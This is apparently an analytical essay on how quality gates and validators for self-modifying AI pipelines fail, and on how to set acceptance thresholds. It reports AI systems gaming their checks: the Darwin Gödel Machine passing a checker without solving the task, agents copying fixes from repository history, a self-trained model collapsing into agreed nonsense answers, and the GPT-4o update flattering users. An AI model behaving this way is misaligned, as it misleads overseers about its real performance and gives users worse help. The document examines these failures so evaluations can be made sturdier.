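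METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four active maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, to allow for the maintainers being stricter or less consistent than the original reviewers.

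After this correction, acceptance rates were still 24 points below test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the bug.

A gate can work with scores that are too high as long as the validator ranks versions correctly, but the ranking can also fail. In METR's study, Claude 4 Opus produced 60 patches that passed the tests, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the same 95 bugs. But METR found little improvement in how many patches maintainers would merge, because many of the newer model's extra passing patches had poor code quality. A gate that used only the tests would have recorded a gain of about 9 points.

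It is less clear whether the gap generally widens as models improve. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but the standard error was 5.5 points. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

Unlike human developers, the agents in the study also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that they are incapable of writing acceptable patches. However, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, met maintainers' merge criteria on 13.4% of the hardest tasks in a benchmark by the company Cognition. Without ordinary test scores for the same tasks, we can't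 tell from this figure whether the gap has narrowed.

### More code, few more releases

A validator can also measure the work at too early a stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the number of commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

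The comparison between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the study has no release figure for agents that work alone, because they can't release software directly. Without those agents, coding activity rose by 140%, still far more than the 30% rise in releases.

Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps on four large marketplaces had generally grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The data fit both explanations.

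The study attributes the gap to the people who still have to review and release the code, not to bad tests. It isn't about self-modifying pipelines, but a pipeline that scores itself by volume, such as code written or tickets closed, would have the same problem. Its gate could confirm a real increase in output that has little effect on users.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also give wrong results on the tasks they do cover. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or description.

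In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task was to write a tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`, which wasn't mentioned in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

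The audit examined the 138 tasks that a strong model struggled with, so the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is lower. It found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, and didn't examine the other 362.

METR's maintainers found fewer wrong rejections. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a valid patch for only one bug. With a sample this small, the true share of such bugs could still be almost 20%. The studies also measured different things. OpenAI looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, whereas METR checked whether particular rejected patches were correct. These results can differ because a flawed test can also reject an incorrect patch.

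OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks more closely, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Five engineers per task, working in parallel, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set by one author, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

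For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was instead that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. This helps explain how the best model scored 80.3% on a benchmark with so many broken tasks. If 249 tasks are broken and 482 are sound, the model's 587 passes must include at least 105 broken tasks. Lenient tests account for at most about 69 of those. In the other 36 or more, the model must have guessed an unstated requirement, worked it out from the surrounding code, or known the answer.

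One way wrong tests block improvements is by making them harder to detect. If the tests for 30% of tasks reject every correct solution, the new version's wins and losses against the old one both fall by 30%. The operator can compensate by running more tasks. If the two versions would disagree on 10% of tasks with correct tests, detecting a true gain of 5 points takes about 350 tasks instead of 240.

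Faults that affect one version more than the other are worse. Suppose the incumbent uses the function name that a test requires, and a candidate uses a different but equally good one. SAGE counts this as a loss for the candidate, and HarnessX rejects the candidate outright under its ban on broken tasks. An edit that changes how the agent names things in general can cause this on many tasks at once, and adding more tasks of the same kind would only confirm the false loss.

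Wrong tests also change what the gate selects for when scores near the top of a benchmark. At least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are flawed, so a model can pass at most about 84% without lucky guesses or leaked answers. The best models had already reached 80.9%. Beyond that point, better repairs can add little to a coding agent's score, and the edits that still raise it mostly help the agent guess what the tests require.

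### Higher scores without better work

An agent can also raise its score by getting around the task. In one run, the Darwin Gödel Machine satisfied its checker without solving the problem the checker was meant to detect. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because if the proposer tries enough edits and the gate keeps whatever scores well, some of the edits it keeps will exploit a weakness in the validator.

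Copying the answer is the simplest shortcut. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and the real repair is often in the project's later history. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied repairs from those histories. Hyrax (2026) describes a test by the coding company Cursor, in which 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful repairs used a fix found in the history or on the web. After Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Some of that drop may be due to losing access to legitimate documentation.

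An edit that tells the agent to "study the project's history first" would appear to be an excellent improvement and pass every statistical test in the gate, but it would not help the agent fix a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

### The rise and fall of true quality

The same thing can happen gradually when a system optimises against an imperfect judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in an artificial setup in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. One model, called the gold standard, stood in for human judgement. They trained a second model, the proxy, to imitate its ratings, then optimised a language model to score well with the proxy.

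True quality, as rated by the gold standard, first rose and then fell, while the gap between the two ratings grew. For reinforcement learning, true quality followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started. The constants α and β depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Quality peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It returns to its starting level when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak, which means the divergence is about 7.4 times its value there.

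An operator who sees only the proxy's score can't tell whether the system has passed the peak. In these experiments, the obvious precaution of penalizing the model for moving too far didn't measurably improve true quality at any given distance. Predicting the peak is also hard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the amount of human preference data changes the curve.

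*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Models trained with these methods tended to write longer answers. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so removing one known bias from a validator may not be enough.

Unlike inflation from the optimizer's curse, this inflation persists on fresh tasks if the same judge rates them. Detecting it requires a different measure of quality.

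A self-modifying harness changes in fewer, larger steps than a model in training, so the formula may not apply to it. Whether and where it peaks depends on how much the proposer's edits can exploit the validator.

### Self-training that collapses

The decline is especially fast when a system scores its own output. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model without giving it any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem. They treated the most common final answer as correct and rewarded the model for each solution that reached it.

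At first this worked about as well as training on correct answers. Its best accuracy matched that method's on two of the three training sets and was roughly double the starting accuracy on all three. But on the hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the model's reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, so all 32 solutions agreed and the reward was close to perfect.

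Majority voting makes this possible because it rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right. Suppose 40% of a model's solutions to a problem give the same wrong answer, 35% give the right one, and the rest are scattered. Voting treats the wrong answer as correct. Training then makes that answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a wider margin. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that optimising for the majority answer drives its probability to 1, even if it is wrong.

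Newer results show that the effect of self-generated rewards depends heavily on the model. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested two such rewards on Qwen and Llama models. Rewarding a model for certainty led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only models with extra training in mathematics. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps.

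*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys newer methods that try to intervene before a wrong majority answer becomes established. It concludes that these methods reduce the problem, but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### When the judge changes

In majority voting, every update to the model also changes the judge. To test whether that matters, Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote once on all the problems, then trained on the stored answers. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with votes from the changing model. The stored answers contained errors, but the model could no longer make wrong answers count as correct by giving them more often.

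Rahman and colleagues provide further evidence that fixed errors do less damage. They replaced some of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most settings, accuracy stayed close to normal with up to 30% wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on maths and science with 70% wrong answers, but Llama models got worse once the share reached 50%. Errors that a system can't influence are therefore fairly tolerable, at least in training. A gate makes fewer and larger decisions, so a single error may matter more.

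An outside judge can change too, for example when a vendor updates the model. If the new judge is only more lenient, using it to score both versions of the pipeline keeps the comparison fair.

A new judge can have different preferences from the one it replaces. If it favours longer answers, the gate starts to accept edits that lengthen them. Each comparison is fair by the new judge's standard, but a series of them can take the system in a direction that the old judge would have rejected. An operator can check for a change in preferences by having the new judge repeat some old decisions and counting how many come out differently.

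### When deployment changes the inputs

A test set that matched real use when its authors wrote it can stop matching because of the release itself. Suppose an agent solves 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones, and 20% of its questions are hard. An edit raises these rates to 96% and 65%. Users notice that the agent copes better and bring it more hard questions, until half are hard. The numbers are invented:

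| | 20% hard questions | 50% hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| New version | 89.8% | 80.5% |

The validator, which still uses the old task mix, gives a score of 89.8%, while production success falls from 88.0% to 80.5%. The edit improved the pipeline, and rolling it back would lower production success further, to 77.5%, unless users went back to easier questions. Adding more tasks with the old mix would not reveal this. The operator has to update the mix and score both versions on it.

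Sengupta relates this problem to performative prediction, a theory of models that change the data on which people later judge them. Repeated retraining settles on a stable version if each update shifts the data only slightly, but it may never settle if the shifts are too large. The proof requires the error to vary smoothly with the model's settings and to have a single minimum. An agent that edits its own code doesn't meet those conditions, and Sengupta leaves open whether the result extends to such agents. Even a stable version is only the best response to the data it causes, and another version might serve users better.

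### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release that combined several of these problems. An update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, passed its tests, but OpenAI had to withdraw it within days. People made the changes rather than a self-modifying pipeline, but the release process was a quality gate with several stages.

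The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering users. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's offline tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests that decided on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honest or useful answers. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the measured results were positive and the objections were subjective.

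The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April and ended the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial would not have helped, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, and they did. Using thumbs ratings as a training reward made this worse, because the reward then had the same bias as the trial's measure of success. OpenAI writes that many people had also come to rely on ChatGPT for very personal advice, which had been less common a year before and had not been a focus of its safety work. Flattery does more harm in personal advice than in help with computer code.

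OpenAI then changed its process to treat behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to stop a release, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the measured results look good. It added tests for sycophancy, promised to give hands-on testing more weight, and planned an optional trial in which users could comment before a release.

The account supports giving experts a veto, but it is only one case, and OpenAI selected it because the release went wrong. It doesn't cover how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happens often, a veto would also block many good changes.

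### Hidden and refreshed tests

Hiding the tests makes it harder for models to learn the answers, and there is strong evidence that public tests leak. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about SWE-bench Verified over up to 15 turns per task, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter name that the task description didn't, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

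The whole environment has to be closed, not just the test file. SWE-bench agents never see the tests, but they could still find the fix in the project's history. In a self-modifying pipeline, the logs that the proposer reads must also omit all test results except the gate's decision.

Hidden tests can still be wrong or incomplete. The faulty tests in both SWE-bench audits were hidden from the agents, which hurt those with correct solutions because they couldn't know which function name the tests expected. OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately for the purpose, with trained reviewers grading the solutions, but admits that this takes a lot of resources.

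Regularly replacing test tasks limits how long a leaked answer is useful, and it can bring the test set closer to current use. But scores from the old and new sets aren't comparable, so the gate has to run the current pipeline on the new tasks before it evaluates another candidate.

### Judges that the system can't influence

Shafayat and colleagues' experiment with stored votes is the best evidence for separating the judge from the system, because only the source of the answers changed. But the judge was still an earlier copy of the same model, so it shared the model's mistakes. It prevented the collapse but added no new knowledge of what was correct.

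In Sengupta's approach, the agent writes tests from a bug description and uses them to guide its search for a repair. A separate set of tests, which the agent never sees, measures the result. The agent's tests count only if they fail on the unrepaired code. This rule is easy to apply and removes tests that would pass whatever the agent did, but it can't remove tests that require the wrong behaviour.

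A judge from another company may still have similar weaknesses, such as a preference for long or confident answers. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, the agents' and engineers' judgements overlapped in 74% of cases in the categories the agents had flagged. But the agents missed many tests that checked too little, reporting this problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. An AI judge may therefore be weakest at noticing what is missing, which is also where a validator needs the most help.

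### Regular samples for human review

People can notice faults that no test covers, but their reviews are slow and noisy. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence that an edit is bad, and reviews need a baseline of known good work.

The noise also limits what a small sample can detect. If reviewers accept 40% of the incumbent's work and look at 100 separate pieces from each version, the difference must be at least about 17 percentage points for the review to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is too coarse for most single edits, but it is enough to check, every 20 or 50 commits, whether a large rise in the validator's score comes with any improvement people can see.

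A small sample of correct answers can catch a collapse. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of their hardest training set, about 170 problems, and used the correct answers only to decide when to stop training. This stopped training close to the best point for all the other test sets. The equivalent in a pipeline is a set of tasks with trusted answers that doesn't influence the gate's individual decisions. If the validator's score keeps rising while the score on this set falls, the operator should stop committing changes and repair the validator.

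The check works only as long as the set stays separate. If the operator rejects individual edits because they do badly on it, the pipeline begins to optimise against that set too.

### Tests built from production failures

Adding failures from real use to the test set is the most direct way to fill its gaps. OpenAI added sycophancy tests after the rollback, and MOSS automatically adds conversations that went badly. Google sells tools that score live conversations with the same measures as the offline tests and group the failures by type. Google argues that with the same measures, worse results in production must come from the agent, but they could also come from changes in the inputs or the judge. Its announcement gives no figures on whether the tools improve agents.

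Tests made up only of tasks an agent has failed are biased against that agent. Suppose the incumbent agent has an 80% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks. In one pass it fails about 200, which become the test set. An identical copy will solve about 160 of those. If the gate uses the recorded failures to score the incumbent at zero, the copy will appear to be about 80 percentage points better. The gate therefore has to rerun the incumbent on these tasks when it tests the candidate.

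Like MOSS's replay, a test set made only of failures misses damage to tasks that used to go well, so the operator has to add a random sample of users' ordinary requests. The set also leaves out failures that nobody notices. Users who enjoy flattery don't complain about it, so a set built only from complaints would have missed GPT-4o's flattery for longer than OpenAI did.

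## Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

Even a gate with a sound validator makes errors, and the best threshold depends on what each kind costs. Suppose a good change gains G, a bad one loses L, and the candidate is good with probability p. Rejecting it leaves everything as it was. Accepting it brings pG − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

p > L / (L + G)

If the gain from a good change (G) equals the loss from a bad one (L), the candidate needs a probability of more than 50% of being good. If L is nine times G, the candidate needs more than 90%. SAGE applies the same formula to single tasks, with a break-even share of wins of λ/(1 + λ), where λ = L/G.

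### What it is worth to be able to undo an edit

In the earlier example of an agent that handles 2,000 conversations a day, a good prompt edit that lowers the failure rate by 3 percentage points for 30 days prevents 1,800 failures. A bad edit that raises the rate by 3 points adds 60 failures for each day it stays in force.

| What happens to a bad edit | Loss, in failures | Accept if p is above |
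|---|---|---|
| The operator undoes it within an hour | 2.5 | 0.1% |
| 5% of users get it, and the operator always catches it after eight days | 24 | 1.3% |
| The same, but one bad edit in five slips through | about 380 | 17% |
| All users get it, and nobody notices for 30 days | 1,800 | 50% |
| It does lasting damage | 16,200 | 90% |

If someone reliably spots and undoes a bad edit within an hour, almost any edit is worth trying. In the third row, undetected bad edits account for 360 of the 380 failures, so better detection would lower the threshold far more than faster rollback would.

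The last row might represent an edit that lets the agent close customers' accounts. Restoring the old instructions doesn't reopen the accounts, and the operator considers the damage as bad as 16,200 failed conversations. Wang and colleagues require λ to be at least 1 in SAGE partly because they treat every commit as irreversible. That argument is weaker where an operator can detect and undo harm quickly, and a λ below 1 could make sense there.

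### Why passing a 5% test isn't enough to know p

The 5% in a significance test is the chance that a worthless candidate passes. The formula needs the chance that a passing candidate is good, which also depends on what share of the proposer's candidates are good. In Hu and Tang's loops, between 4% and 39% of later rewrites were improvements. Suppose a gate passes 80% of good edits and 5% of the others. If 39% of 1,000 proposals are good, 312 good edits and about 31 others pass, so an accepted edit has a 91% chance of being good. If only 4% are good, 32 good edits and 48 others pass, and the chance is 40%.

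The same test result would therefore justify the account-closing edit from the first proposer but not from the second. For a prompt edit that the operator can undo, 40% is enough in the first three rows of the table.

### Expected gain and the proposer's record

Real gains vary in size, so it is more useful to ask whether the expected true gain is positive. Suppose the true gains of a proposer's edits follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and the measurement error has standard deviation e. After a measured gain of x, the expected true gain is a weighted average of x and m:

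expected gain = (s²x + e²m) / (s² + e²)

The noisier the test, the more weight goes to the proposer's average. The result is positive when

x > −m · e²/s²

If proposed changes average −0.5 points with a spread of 1 point, and the measurement error is 2 points, the measured gain x gets a weight of 1/5 and the average gets 4/5. The expected gain is then 0.2x − 0.4, which is positive only if x is above 2 points. Halving the error to 1 point makes the weights equal, so the expected gain becomes 0.5x − 0.25 and the threshold falls to 0.5 points.

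*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) derives the same threshold for product tests at Netflix. The threshold depends heavily on the proposer. At an error of 2 points, it would be 8 points for a proposer whose edits average −2, but only 0.5 points for one whose edits average −0.5 with a spread of 2, because a high score is more likely to reflect a real improvement when the edits vary more in quality. If edits help on average, the threshold is below zero, and the gate should accept even a candidate that measures slightly worse. Hu and Tang's first rewrites on TREC probably helped on average.

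The operator can estimate m and s from a log of all measured gains, including those of rejected edits. If measured gains have a variance of 5 and test noise contributes 4, the true gains have a variance of 1. But with 50 past proposals, that estimate has a standard error of about 1. A true variance of 2 would put the threshold at 1 point, and a variance of 0.5 would put it at 4. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reviews methods that don't assume a normal distribution. One method randomly splits every past test into two halves and estimates how well the result of one half predicts the result of the other.

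The closest test of this idea in language-model loops, Hu and Tang's gate with shrinkage, did worse than the greedy rule.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

The same assumptions help decide how to divide a testing budget. Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, give a closed formula for what a test is worth on average. With v = s² + e², it is

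value = (s²/√v) · φ(m√v/s²) + m · Φ(m√v/s²)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. The table applies it to the proposer with an average of −0.5 and a spread of 1. Each row uses the same number of task runs, and the gains of accepted edits add up.

| Proposals tested | Measurement error | Best threshold | Total expected gain | Total with a 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
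| 1 | 0.5 points | 0.1 points | 0.16 points | 0.12 points |
| 4 | 1 point | 0.5 points | 0.40 points | 0.23 points |
| 16 | 2 points | 2 points | 0.47 points | 0.32 points |
| 64 | 4 points | 8 points | 0.11 points | 0.04 points |

Of these four options, sixteen rough tests do best. Running one precise test leaves fifteen proposals untried, while running 64 makes each test so noisy that only 2% of proposals reach the threshold. The 5% test is too strict in the first three rows and too loose in the last.

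The best division also depends on how often very large gains occur. Internet companies face this question with A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to random groups of users. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) concludes that a few large tests are best when most of the gain comes from typical ideas. Many small tests are better when most of the gain comes from rare, unpredictable successes, because even a small test can detect a huge effect.

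The preliminary version, *A/B Testing* (2018), puts the dividing line at a tail coefficient of 3, where effects twice as large are eight times as rare. The coefficient estimated from about 1,500 experiments was 1.15 for the success rate of searches on Microsoft's Bing, so effects twice as large are only 2.2 times as rare. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a marketing newsletter, reports that the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains. The average test had about 20 million users. By the 2018 estimates, tests with 1 to 5 million users would have captured much of the value, and running 20% more tests, each with fewer users, would have raised the expected gain by 18.5%.

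For two measures of long-run engagement, the coefficients were close to 4, which favours fewer, larger tests. Bing's engineers consider these measures more important, but changes in them are so hard to detect that most decisions are based on the short-run measures. Anyone running a pipeline with a quick validator and slow production results faces the same choice.

None of the studies of self-modifying systems described so far estimates a tail coefficient. But one to four accepted edits brought most of the improvement in each of SkillOpt's finished guides, which suggests that a few edits matter much more than the rest.

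A platform with many ideas and few test subjects can also test in two phases. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* (2026) describes a split between screening and confirmation, like the one in SGM, that lets a platform save its large samples for the ideas that pass screening.

### Thresholds at eBay, Netflix and Bing

Companies that estimated the best threshold from their own records often found it far looser than 5%. In *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017), Goldberg and Johndrow calculated that eBay should adopt a change if its one-sided p-value is below 0.45, which is close to the greedy rule's threshold of 0.5. The 0.45 threshold applies to a single test, but eBay often tested the same feature several times.

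Sudijono and colleagues found that the best threshold for one group of Netflix tests was also closer to 0.5 than to 0.05. In their simulations, a threshold of 0.05 lost up to nearly 80% of the achievable gain. They calculated that 0.05 would be right only if putting an idea into use cost roughly a year's work by several engineers, about nine times what the average idea loses, or if losses counted about 60 times as much as gains.

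They also prove that a team with no record of past tests can minimise its largest possible shortfall against a perfect decision-maker by adopting every idea with a positive measured effect. This justification for the greedy rule applies only if gains and losses count equally, and it no longer fits once the team has a record showing that most proposals do harm.

Even a small cost per commit changes the answer when gains have fat tails. For a typical Bing test, Azevedo and colleagues calculate these thresholds:

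| Cost of putting an idea into use, as a gain in quality | Required measured gain, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| 0.01% | 2.39 |
| 0.05% | 3.61 |

Most ordinary gains in such data are luck, so after shrinkage they are too small to cover even the lower cost. Very large gains shrink little, so a cost five times as high raises the threshold by only half. In a self-modifying pipeline, each commit can make the instructions longer and more likely to contradict each other, as the accumulated reminders in HarnessX did. An operator who ignores this hidden cost will set the threshold too low. Sudijono and colleagues mention a similar cost for product changes.

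### What carries over to self-modifying systems

Self-modifying pipelines also have more ideas than they can test thoroughly, and they can keep a record of past results. The case for basing the threshold on costs, noise and the proposer's record therefore applies to them too, but several other assumptions don't.

The Bing model assumes that the gains from different ideas add up. But edits to one set of instructions often conflict, and only one of several rewrites of the same paragraph can be used. Sudijono and colleagues show that the best number of tests is much smaller when a company can adopt only one of the ideas it tests.

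The model also draws every proposal from the same distribution. In Hu and Tang's loops, first rewrites often helped and later ones mostly didn't, so a threshold based on early rounds would be too loose for later ones. The operator has to give recent proposals more weight, which leaves less data for the estimate.

Above all, the Bing model treats all tests as simultaneous, whereas in a self-modifying pipeline accepted changes shape later proposals. Suppose a commit gains 0.2 points but makes the instructions harder to edit, so the average later proposal falls from −0.5 to −0.7. At a measurement error of 1 point, the formula above puts the value of testing each later proposal at 0.06 points instead of 0.10. Over 50 proposals this costs 2 points, ten times what the commit gained. The effect can also go the other way, which is the argument for keeping versions that score worse. The rule should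 therefore count

expected gain now + expected change in the value of later proposals

and nobody has a reliable way to measure the second term. The weak correlation between an agent's own score and the success of its descendants shows how hard it is to predict. Even for ordinary product tests, Sudijono and colleagues find little research on how false positives affect later ideas. They suggest that a company could adopt changes on weak evidence but develop new ideas only from results that pass a stricter test. This limits the spread of errors, whereas an archive does the reverse and builds on weak versions in case they lead somewhere.

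The threshold may also affect what a proposer submits. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models employees who earn a bonus when a test leads to a launch. Weak ideas sometimes pass by luck, so the bonus can make them worth testing. Giving employees a share of an idea's long-run value discourages this, but less so when the company can't charge them fully for harmful launches. In some cases the best contract includes a bonus. A language model that is only instructed to propose edits has no such contract. But if the operator trains it to get edits accepted, a loose gate could teach it to submit many weak ones.

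### An illustration: a customer-service agent that edits its own instructions

The design below applies these rules to the agent that handles 2,000 conversations a day. Its numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has tested the design as a whole.

The proposer tries changes on copies of the agent in an isolated environment and runs each new version on 100 stored tasks. Every version that works goes into an archive and can become a parent, with higher scores favoured. Customers never see these versions. The experiments with such archives did not compare them with a greedy gate.

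Once a week, the operator nominates one version for deployment and compares it with the incumbent on 1,500 tasks that the search has not used. If the two versions disagree on 10% of tasks, the measured gain has a standard error of 0.82 points. The operator should interpret that gain using the record of earlier nominees, because nominees are a selected group. Suppose their true gains averaged −0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1 point. A measured gain of x points then implies an expected gain of 0.6x − 0.2 points. An edit to the agent's wording passes if the expected gain is positive, which happens when the measured gain exceeds 0.33 points, or five more wins than losses.

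Although the operator could undo such an edit, the threshold counts losses in full because a monitor would not quickly detect a drop of half a point, so nobody would undo it. An edit with lasting effects, such as one that grants permission to close accounts, must have a 90% probability of being good. That requires a measured gain of about 1.7 points, or 26 net wins. Confirmation on unused data worked well in Wu and colleagues' simulations, but none of the experiments described so far tested cost-based thresholds in a self-modifying pipeline.

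The agent must never fail at certain tasks, such as checking a customer's identity before discussing an account, keeping to the refund limit, and calling a human when someone mentions self-harm. Each candidate version does 300 runs of these tasks, and a single failure blocks it. A version that fails 1% of the time would still pass about one time in 20, so the most serious limits should be enforced outside the agent's instructions. For example, the payment software can refuse any refund above a fixed sum.

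The noninferiority margins of Feng and colleagues offer a model for ordinary tasks, but proving that a nominee stays within them for many groups of tasks requires a lot of testing. With five groups of 300 tasks and a margin of 5 points, a 5% test in each group would reject about half of all nominees that are exactly as good as the incumbent. This design therefore blocks a nominee only if its measured loss exceeds 4 points in at least one group, which happens by chance to about 7% of equally good nominees. Wang and colleagues tested a similar cap, but only as one part of SAGE.

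More evidence is worth gathering only when a wrong decision would do serious harm. A wording edit with a measured gain of 0.4 points is close to the threshold, but its expected gain is nearly zero, so either decision is fine. An account-closing edit with a measured gain of 1.2 points has a 79% probability of being good, so the operator runs 1,500 more tasks. If the combined gain is still 1.2 points, the probability rises to 94% and the edit passes. Repeated checks are valid under this calculation only if the record describes the new nominee correctly. PACE's guarantee doesn't depend on such a record.

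A nominee that passes goes first to 5% of users, with the monitoring and rollback described earlier. Operators of ordinary software commonly release changes this way, but neither MOSS nor Agentic Harness Engineering tested such a stage.

The operator uses retests to decide whether to change the threshold. Every few months, the operator takes ten nominees that just missed the threshold for wording edits and ten that just passed, and tests them on new tasks against the versions they were meant to replace. If the threshold is right, both groups have an average gain close to zero. The operator loosens the gate if the near misses help and tightens it if the narrow passes do harm. A long run without commits is not a reason to loosen the gate, since the proposer may have run out of good edits. Cai and colleagues used such retests to diagnose their gate, not to adjust it.
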